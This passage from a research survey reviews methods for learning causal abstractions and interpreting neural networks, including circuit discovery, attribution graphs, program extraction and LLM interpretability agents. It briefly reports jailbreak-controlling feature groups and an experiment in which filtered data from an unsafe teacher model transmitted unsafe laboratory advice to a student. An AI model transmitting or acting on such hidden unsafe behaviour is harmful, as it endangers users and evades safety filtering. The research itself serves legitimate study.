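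Causal sufficiency fails here too, because the 96 variables don't include the digits. Two neurons in the first layer that both depend on the last digit will vary together without either affecting the other. Researchers could avoid this problem by including the digits among the variables, but they would still have to deal with the lack of noise.

The theory also assumes that researchers know how many factors there are. On the network, Saulus and colleagues chose the number by how well each model predicted held-out data. They leave the effects of choosing the wrong number to future work. With too few factors, the model might drop a variable or merge two into one. With too many, it might split a variable or add a meaningless factor. An auditor studying a language model would have no obvious way to choose the number, even roughly.

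Perhaps the most important gap is that nobody has tried to change the network's answers by editing a learned factor. The clamped runs helped train the model, but the scores above are correlations measured on 1,000 ordinary inputs. A direct test would be easy to set up. The network should normally answer no for 15, which is divisible by 3 but odd. Researchers could run it on 15 and set the neurons behind the divisibility-by-2 factor to the values they take on an even number. If the network uses this factor as expected, it should answer yes. Saulus and colleagues name steering experiments as a priority for future work.

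It is also unclear how well the method would scale. Checking the order of the layers takes little compute, because the amount grows only with the number of neurons times the number of factors. Finding a good solution is harder: each reported model was the best of at least 60 runs, and a run could pass over the data up to 50,000 times. The team says that applying the method to larger language or vision models will require better optimization.

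### What other methods need to know in advance

Several older methods also learn some or all of a causal abstraction, but they generally need more information or stronger assumptions. Causal feature learning, which Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed in the 2010s, looks for high-level causes and effects in detailed measurements such as images. It groups low-level states that have the same effect, so many different images can count as one value of a cause. According to Massidda and colleagues, it requires at least the graph of the high-level model, so the researcher must already know which variables the model contains and how they are connected.

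Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, ask the researcher to sort the low-level variables into groups. In one of their examples, the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal form a group, and the high-level variable is the number of calories:

calories = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein.

The researcher must also state which causal relations are possible between the groups. Neural networks then learn the functions of the high-level model from low-level data. In a variant of the method, the networks also learn the representations, which reduces the need to specify the groups in advance.

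A second example shows why the causal assumptions are necessary. Patients can take two doses of a drug, and wealthier patients are more likely both to take them and to benefit from them. If we merge the doses into one variable for complete treatment and leave out wealth, a high-level model can still match all the observational data, in which 85% of fully treated patients recover. But the model is wrong if it uses that figure as the effect of treatment, because only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both doses.

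*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* needs a small set of paired examples, with measurements of both the low-level and the high-level variables, and many more low-level measurements. It doesn't require the groups or the high-level graph. The program fits the alignment map by linear regression on the pairs, uses it to convert all the low-level data, then applies LiNGAM, the method for linear non-Gaussian models, to find the high-level arrows. Where the high-level graph has no path between two variables, the program can also rule out causal paths between the corresponding groups of low-level variables. In simulations, Massidda and colleagues needed about as many paired examples as there were low-level variables to match ordinary LiNGAM's accuracy, but the search was faster. For a language model, someone would have to name the high-level variables and label their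 values to create the paired examples, which is the step that automatic discovery is supposed to replace. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, by Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2024), also needs information about both levels to learn a map between them.

*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), by Armin Kekić and colleagues, learns a simplified causal model of what affects one variable the researcher chooses. It uses data from shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable without cutting it off from its causes. For a chatbot, the chosen variable might be the probability of refusing a request. The researcher wouldn't have to guess the reasons for refusal beforehand, but the model could leave out mechanisms that matter only for other behavior.

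In *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024) come closest to the goal of Saulus and colleagues, because they also assume no information about the high-level model. Several high-level models are usually consistent with the same low-level system, so the method needs a further criterion to choose one. One of their criteria resembles principal component analysis and has a causal interpretation. Their approach works only for linear models, linear maps and shift interventions, and each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable.

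| Method | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | Detailed measurements and the high-level graph |
| Neural causal abstractions | Low-level data, groups of variables (except in one variant) and causal constraints |
| Linear abstraction learning (Massidda and colleagues) | Low-level data and some paired high-level measurements |
| Targeted reduction | Data from shift interventions and a target variable |
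| Unsupervised linear abstraction (Zhu and colleagues) | A linear low-level system and a criterion for choosing among consistent models |
| Factor graphs (Saulus and colleagues) | Activations and the number of factors |

A small model of a large network will probably lose some information that matters, whichever method researchers use. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the problem with two cheap insurance plans, one that approves 90% of claims and one that approves 10%. If the high-level model represents both with the single value "cheap plan", the effect of giving someone a cheap plan is ambiguous, and the usual definition of causal abstraction doesn't apply.

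Projected abstraction addresses this problem by interpreting a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions it could stand for. If the two cheap plans are equally common, the model predicts that a cheap plan approves 50% of claims, which is correct on average but wrong for both plans. A learned factor in a neural network could hide a similar difference if two activation patterns give it the same value but lead to different behavior. An auditor who relied on the average might not notice that one of the patterns leads to harmful behavior.

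## Extracting circuits, subspaces and programs without a guarantee

Saulus and colleagues' method is supported by theorems, but the largest trained network they applied it to had 96 hidden neurons. Interpretability researchers have automated parts of their manual work, and some of the resulting methods run on language models with billions of parameters. None of these methods has an identifiability theorem, so two runs may return different models that fit equally well. Most also require a person to fill in part of the high-level model.

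| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Unknowns it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | Normal and corrupted prompts for one task | A subgraph of the network's components | Arrows, but between components |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt and a dictionary of features | Active features joined by weighted arrows | Arrows, plus candidate variables and their locations once someone has grouped the features |
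| Subspace discovery | Activations | Groups of coordinates | Candidate variables and the alignment map |
| Program extraction | A small network and inputs for its task | A short program | All four |

### Pruning a network down to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes three steps that researchers usually follow to find circuits by hand. They choose a behavior and collect prompts that produce it, decide which parts of the network to treat as units, and repeatedly swap activations to find which connections matter. The paper introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that automates the third step.

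ACDC needs two versions of each prompt. One normal prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small continues with a number above 17. In the corrupted version, the first year ends in 01, so there is no reason to avoid any particular number. The units are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

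1. Start with a graph H that contains every connection in the full network G.
2. Take one connection into the current unit, and replace the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full network. Remove the connection permanently if

   D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ,

   where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.
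4. Repeat for the unit's other connections, then move to the next unit.

On this task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in theirs.

However, the list of 68 connections doesn't show that the network is comparing two numbers. Researchers still have to work out what each component computes, a step Conmy and colleagues left to future work. An attention head is also not a high-level variable, since the same head can carry different information on different prompts.

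The circuit ACDC finds can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the task. For two tiny transformers built from known programs, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros. The order of the tests can also matter. Suppose either of two heads is enough to supply the answer. ACDC drops whichever head it tests first, because removing it barely changes the output, and then keeps the other, which has become essential.

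### Faster searches

ACDC has to run the network again for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by using gradients to estimate all the effects at once. For a connection from unit u to unit v,

effect ≈ (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the normal prompt) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to v's input).

These estimates can be poor for a change as large as a swap, so a variant called EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the two prompts. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. Another problem is that most methods assume a circuit is the same at every position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) lets the circuit vary by position.

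Faster methods sometimes find less accurate circuits. On a copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with the slower ACDC at equal circuit sizes in four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. This may be because EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so the highest-scoring ones don't necessarily form a complete path from input to output.

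### Different circuits for the same computation

The main experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) tested whether different circuits mean that a network uses different algorithms. In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

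The circuits differed a lot. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 39% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 37%. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more in all five models, so someone who looked only at the graphs might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

Other tests suggest that the computation is the same across bands. When the team added connections found in only one band's circuits to the core that all bands shared, accuracy on the other bands improved 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between that core and the full circuits. The team also swapped the activations at the last word between prompts from different bands in those models, and the output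 followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time.

The circuits are not fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The team attributes the difference to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. The imbalance did not appear in a second task, matching a verb to its subject.

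A control experiment makes the main result more convincing by showing that the tests can detect two mechanisms when two exist. The team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first word. In six of them, separate tests confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

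How researchers score a circuit can hide all of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections that the search removed. For the core shared by all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%.

Méloux and colleagues had counted thousands of valid explanations for networks with a handful of neurons. These results show a milder form of the same problem in networks with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where ACDC returns one of many circuits that work about equally well. Running it several times and keeping the connections found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But repeated runs take a lot of compute, and the full set of extractions took about 736 GPU-hours.

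### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers are large units that can do several jobs at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which instead use learned features as nodes, so each node is more likely to have a recognizable meaning.

The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input. Researchers put transcoders in place of the MLP layers and run a prompt. They then freeze the attention patterns and every other nonlinear step at the values they took on that prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the model is then linear around that input, so one can calculate the strength of each arrow directly. For features s and t, it is

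(activation of s) × (output direction of s) · J · (input direction of t),

where J describes how signals travel from s to t through the frozen model. The graph also includes the words of the prompt and the candidate next words. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, adds error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

These arrows have a better basis than those in Causal Concept Graphs because they come from the model's weights, not from correlations. But they describe a partly replaced model on one prompt. With attention frozen, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

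Even after pruning, a graph may have hundreds of features, many of them nearly redundant, so researchers group similar features into supernodes. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the supernodes might be "Dallas", "capital", "Texas" and "say Austin", with an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin". This graph closely resembles a high-level model, except that "Texas" is only one value of a variable. The graph for a city in another state would have that state in place of "Texas", and someone would have to compare many graphs to work out that the network has a variable for the state.

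### Grouping features automatically

Until recently, researchers did the grouping by hand, which can take one or two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do it for 5 to 60 cents. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or removes groups.

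The team compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model a group's description and ten features, and asked which feature belonged to the group. It chose correctly 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size. Guessing would score 10%. When the task was to pick out matching texts, the model scored 82% for both kinds of group. These scores show that the groups are easy to describe, but not that the network uses them.

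A second test addressed that question more directly. On 100 questions that require first identifying a state or country and then its capital, the method found a group for the intermediate place in 97. Turning that group off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely, which is good evidence that the groups affect the answer. But GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt, from which it could presumably infer the intermediate place (Texas for Dallas, for example) and therefore which groups to look for. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

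Patel and colleagues also searched without a hypothesis. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, a language model narrowed these down to ten, and the researchers found two of the ten interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicted "Fork". River features were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Gemma may have been planning ahead, but the team didn't test this by changing those features.

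The method ignores where features occur and which arrows connect them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups units by their causal role. It measures how much each word of the prompt contributes to a unit's activation and how much the unit contributes to each candidate answer. It groups units only if they are similar on both measures, so two units that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions tend to end up in different groups. Language models then write and score labels for the groups.

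In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The team checked the labels by using them to predict how each group affected the answers. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.81 for automatic labels and 0.65 for human ones. They also found groups that controlled whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) produced harmful medical advice. But Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, much as Saulus and colleagues had to choose the number of factors.

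A third approach, used in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, applies fixed rules to group features by their responses to a few extra prompts about chosen concepts. Across 45,596 interventions in Gemma-2-2B, the groups had the predicted effects in all four subject areas tested. The method is less useful for finding unexpected concepts because someone has to choose the concepts first.

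### Splitting activations into subspaces

Huang and Hahn's *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (August 2025) describes a method that looks for whole variables rather than individual values. A variable has only one value at a time, so if the previous word is "the", it can't also be "a". Huang and Hahn argue that a network can therefore pack all the values of one variable into the same small subspace, as long as the subspaces of different variables are perpendicular.

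To find these subspaces, the method rotates the activations and cuts the new coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds the closest match for every activation among all the others. It then adjusts the rotation R to

minimize the average over activations n of Σₛ distance(block s of Rhₙ, its nearest neighbor in block s),

where hₙ is the nth activation vector.

To see why this can work, suppose a layer has two dimensions, which store two digits, a and b, and we record each of the 100 combinations once. If we split the layer along its original axes, every point has nine others with the same a and nine with the same b, so all the nearest-neighbor distances are zero. If we first rotate by 30 degrees, the first coordinate becomes a combination of a and b that is different for all 100 points, so none of its distances is zero. Only rotations that put the digits back on separate axes bring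 the total to zero.

The method also has to choose the block sizes. It starts with small blocks of equal size and merges any two that share too much information, until no such pair is left.

Huang and Hahn point out that minimizing these distances roughly minimizes the dependence between blocks. The method therefore resembles independent component analysis (ICA), except that it looks for groups of coordinates instead of single ones. It probably shares ICA's weakness and would not give a sum its own block in a layer that also stores the numbers being added.

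The team tested the method on two circuits in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had worked out. They changed one piece of information at a time, such as the previous word, and measured how much of the effect each block carried. They scored the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks carry the effect equally and close to 1 when one block carries almost all of it. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for random rotations. The researchers consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because they used these same tests to choose the method's settings.

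Individual blocks also seemed to have consistent meanings. For one occurrence of the word "a", four blocks in the same layer encoded the word itself, the word before it ("under"), its position in the text, and the topic (permits and licenses). Some of the smaller blocks had no clear meaning.

For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict common knowledge. One prompt contains the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model then has to name the field. It can answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the prompt in about 60% of such cases. The team then replaced the values in one block of 256 dimensions with those from a version of the prompt with a made-up name, for which the model had no stored facts. With this change, Qwen followed the prompt every time. Values from a version that disrupted only the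 link to the earlier sentence had no effect through this block, but they did through another. The two blocks seem to handle different sources of knowledge, and the team found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B. They caution that nobody knows the detailed circuits in these models.

Huang and Hahn do not learn arrows or functions. They suggest examining the model's weights to find which blocks each attention head reads from and writes to. The circuit would be the same for every prompt, unlike an attribution graph, but they leave building it to future work.

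### From a recurrent network to a Python program

Program extraction is the only one of these approaches meant to supply the functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers in the 1990s were already turning recurrent networks into finite state machines, which move between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next.

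In Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a method called MIPS goes from a recurrent network to Python code:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task, and search for the smallest one that makes no errors.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same behavior, so MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to reach a standard form, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
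3. Collect the hidden states from many inputs and group them into clusters. If the clusters form a regular grid, give each one whole-number coordinates. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the number of clusters is a power of two, they may instead stand for combinations of true-or-false bits.
4. The network is now a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Search for the shortest formula that reproduces this table, which is known as symbolic regression.

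For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits. The extracted program computes

output = carry XOR s XOR t, and new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1,

where s and t are the next digits of the two numbers. This is the method that children learn for adding columns of digits, and no one had supplied it. The team also used a program verifier to prove that the code adds binary numbers of any length correctly.

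The simplification in step 2 can determine whether a program is readable. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has seen, the unsimplified program was full of constants such as 198 and 483, while the simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs describe the same network, and converting to the standard form only makes the description more convenient.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 from input-output examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly.

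MIPS supplies all four unknowns. The bits or integers are the variables, the formulas give the functions and arrows, and the clusters are the alignment map. It can do this because a recurrent network applies the same update at every step and its whole memory is one short list of numbers, the hidden state. If the table is exact, the program also predicts the effect of replacing the whole hidden state with the hidden state from another input, since that state is in the table too.

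These conditions are hard to meet in larger networks. MIPS tries every possible assignment of bits to clusters, and there are 4! = 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. The method also fails when noise blurs the clusters, or when a network keeps a running quantity that isn't a whole number, as happened when the task was to find the most common number so far.

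### Decompiling transformers

Transformers have no single hidden state to cluster, so program extraction needs a different starting point. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions, another combines information from them, and a third transforms each position separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes how researchers can compile RASP programs into transformers, or restrict training so that the resulting transformer always corresponds to a program. Neither approach gives a program for a transformer trained in the normal way.

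*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small GPT-2-style transformers. It first proves that such a network can be rewritten exactly as a program if its normalization steps, which rescale the activations, can be replaced with linear ones. The program has a variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so it can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines.

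The second stage shortens the program. Gradient descent removes the parts that have little effect on the output, and the method replaces learned tables with simple operations, such as "select matching letters", wherever this preserves the behavior. The team counts the result as a success if it matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. The method reduced the 16 million lines to three, which count the letters and output the most frequent one. A single-layer network yielded an equivalent program.

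Other programs are almost as short. One sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the current one. Another copies a string with no repeated letters by finding where the current letter appeared before and outputting the letter after it. A circuit for copying would need connections from every position in the string, because the relevant letter could be anywhere, and it would apply only to strings of one length.

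Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs with fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs with up to 150. The networks solved the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets). Extraction worked on all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. It failed for every network that couldn't handle the longer inputs, and the team takes this as a sign that such networks contain no short program. That is plausible, but a failed extraction isn't enough to show it, because the method also failed on five languages where the networks did generalize.

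Even a successfully extracted program may disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs, and different random seeds can produce different programs, although these are often similar.

### Circuits without functions, programs without scale

ACDC and attribution graphs work on language models, but they only list parts and connections, so a person or another model has to work out what those parts compute. Program extraction gives the computation itself, but so far mainly for small networks that do one well-defined task.

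This is partly because a program has to explain much more than a circuit does. A circuit can include a component that nobody understands, as long as keeping it preserves the output, whereas a program needs a rule for every remaining component, and that rule has to work on every input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that the model may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. For instance, language models have pairs of attention heads that copy repeated text in the same way as the extracted copying program.

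One could try combining the approaches by using Huang and Hahn's subspaces as variables, finding the arrows from the weights, and fitting a formula to each variable. The subspaces might be too coarse for this, because the search started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, while an algorithm may depend on a single bit.

Researchers could test any model from such a pipeline with the same interchange interventions they use on a handwritten one, using more swaps to account for the wider search.

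## Language-model agents that propose and test explanations

After circuit discovery, someone still has to work out what each component computes, and a language model can do much of this work. Researchers give the language model tools for examining a network, and often a circuit that another method has found. The language model writes a hypothesis about what a component does, runs interventions to test it, and revises it if it fails the test. Researchers call a system that works in this loop an agent. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an agent that uses a probe to check whether a network's activations reveal gender, then turns the probe into a steering vector to test whether the network uses that information.

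Unlike causal discovery or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an agent can name its variables and describe how the network computes them. But no theorem guarantees that it will find the right variables, so the argument for using agents depends on experiments.

### Explaining a circuit one component at a time

In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, introduced an agent named HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). One of its test cases is a small transformer that reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE takes the circuit's components one at a time:

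1. Observe. The agent writes and runs code to inspect the component. Here it found that the outputs of an MLP layer differed in size between "x" and other letters.
2. Hypothesize. It proposed that the layer detects "x".
3. Validate. It plans an intervention and states in advance which result would count against the hypothesis. Here the plan was to swap the layer's activations between "x" and other letters, and check that the output changed as if the letters had changed.
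4. Revise. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

At the end, HYVE gives each component one of five role labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers with 163 labeled components. Each transformer began as a program in RASP, the language that imitates a transformer's operations. A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each variable in the same part of the network. The program therefore gives the correct explanation of the network, and that explanation is unlikely to be in a paper the agent was trained on. The team left out two circuits for indirect object identification because language models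 may have memorized published accounts of that task.

| Model running HYVE | Role labels correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models scored the descriptions and tasks, and the team kept the lower score. Role labels are fairly easy to get right, since always answering "mapper" would be correct for 44% of the components. The descriptions are a better test of whether HYVE found the right function, and even the best models earned less than 60% of the available points.

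### Good hypotheses and weak tests

Khan and colleagues suggest that generating hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck. They examined 17 components by hand and found that the three stronger models' hypotheses followed fully from their own observations in all but one case. The validation plans were worse, averaging 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 2. Almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans were not carried out.

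However, a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong. The ratings show that the models used their evidence, which is easier than finding the correct mechanism. The benchmark also makes guessing fairly easy, because the programs are all human-written and do familiar things such as counting and sorting. Without the validation step, Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks, compared with 83% for the full loop.

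A correct answer can give little evidence of how an agent reached it. On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified tasks as accurately as HYVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

The models' ranking changed on a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers. Human raters judged that Claude correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, GPT-5.4 explained 6, and Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, explained 1. Gemini often treated a component as a cause because the component's activations correlated with the answer, even though intervening on it had little effect. A single circuit can't establish a general ranking, but the result suggests that success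 on compiled programs may not carry over to normally trained networks.

In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results. His system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalize.

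### Why matching published explanations is a poor test

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent reached the same conclusions as human experts on six circuits from published papers. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14 tool calls for each component. A second language model then matched its explanations to the published ones.

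The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but the same language model did about as well in a much simpler system that gave it a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. Either letting the agent run its own experiments adds little on these tasks, or the score doesn't measure what it adds.

The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head in a Pythia-160M circuit as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text samples, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the published label would lose points, even though it might be right.

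A more serious problem is that Claude may be recalling published findings rather than discovering them. When the team asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for indirect object identification, without any experiments, it listed particular heads by layer and number and described their roles. This hadn't been obvious during the analysis because Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and its answers still contained mistakes. Claude also guessed an algorithm close to the published one for a task about which object is in which box, though it didn't claim to know the paper.

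To find out how much the evidence mattered, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. This could mean Claude was remembering the answer or could still detect the real pattern.

Memorization also affects tests of causal discovery. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5-nano to list the arrows in five benchmark networks from memory. It gave an almost perfect list for Asia, a small network about lung disease, but recalled little or nothing of the other four.

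One solution is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. The grade still depends on human judgment.

### Scoring explanations by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it writes. The team swaps each set separately and defines

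distance between two heads = ½ × (change after swapping where they look + change after swapping what they write),

where "change" is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities moved. They then check whether the heads that an agent groups together are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. The resulting silhouette score runs from −1 to 1.

Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores fell in between, from −0.13 to 0.07. The one-shot system again scored similarly, from −0.09 to 0.02.

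This measure evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly, and still get the highest possible score. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found. An interchange intervention can test the description itself if the description is precise enough to predict an output.

### Mechanist and the search for new mechanisms

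Wang, Fang and colleagues introduced Mechanist in August 2026. Unlike HYVE, which explains circuits that someone else has found, Mechanist starts from a broad research topic. Separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results, and decide what to revise, while an orchestrator coordinates them. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields. The experiment agent has a library of 32 interpretability methods, including activation patching, circuit discovery and SAEs, with code and advice on what to do when each one fails.

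The case study closest to a high-level causal model concerns beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model might then be asked where the final is, or where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found one attention head that mattered for the question about James and three that mattered for the question about reality.

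| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on what is true |
|---|---|---|
| The head for attributed beliefs | Fell from 86% to 34% | Remained at 71% |
| The three heads for reality | Rose to 100% | Fell from 78% to 21% |

Zeroing random heads changed little, and the model's general ability to predict text was almost unaffected. Mechanist also found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another family of language models. It then trained a small classifier to recognize the type of question and strengthened the matching head. This raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by a net 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points from adding a hint to the prompt.

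These are real interventions with sensible controls, and they show that the heads matter, but it is less clear that they represent beliefs. The heads might simply control whether the model copies an answer from the prompt or recalls one from memory, much like the two blocks that Huang and Hahn found in Qwen. One could test this with prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone.

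Another case study measures behavior and doesn't identify an internal mechanism. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a "student" on them. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student with a normal teacher and 20.3% without this training. The main text names Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This discrepancy matters because the teacher and student start from the same model in the standard version of the experiment.

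In the last example, Mechanist searched the labels of an existing SAE for Evo2, a model that generates DNA, and strengthened a feature linked to alpha helices, a common protein structure. The predicted helix content of 900 generated sequences averaged 56.6%, up from 43.8%. Strengthening a random feature had no such effect. The candidate variable and its label already existed, and Mechanist showed that the variable was useful.

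### How Mechanist checks its claims

The verification agent checks whether the data and metrics are sound and whether every reported result comes from an experiment that finished. If a result supports the hypothesis, the agent repeats the test with other methods, data or models. The run ends if the results are reliable and hold up under these changes. Otherwise, another agent uses the verification agent's feedback and a separate review by GPT-5.4 to decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. Mechanist then reruns the revised stage and checks it again, until the results hold up or the revision budget runs out.

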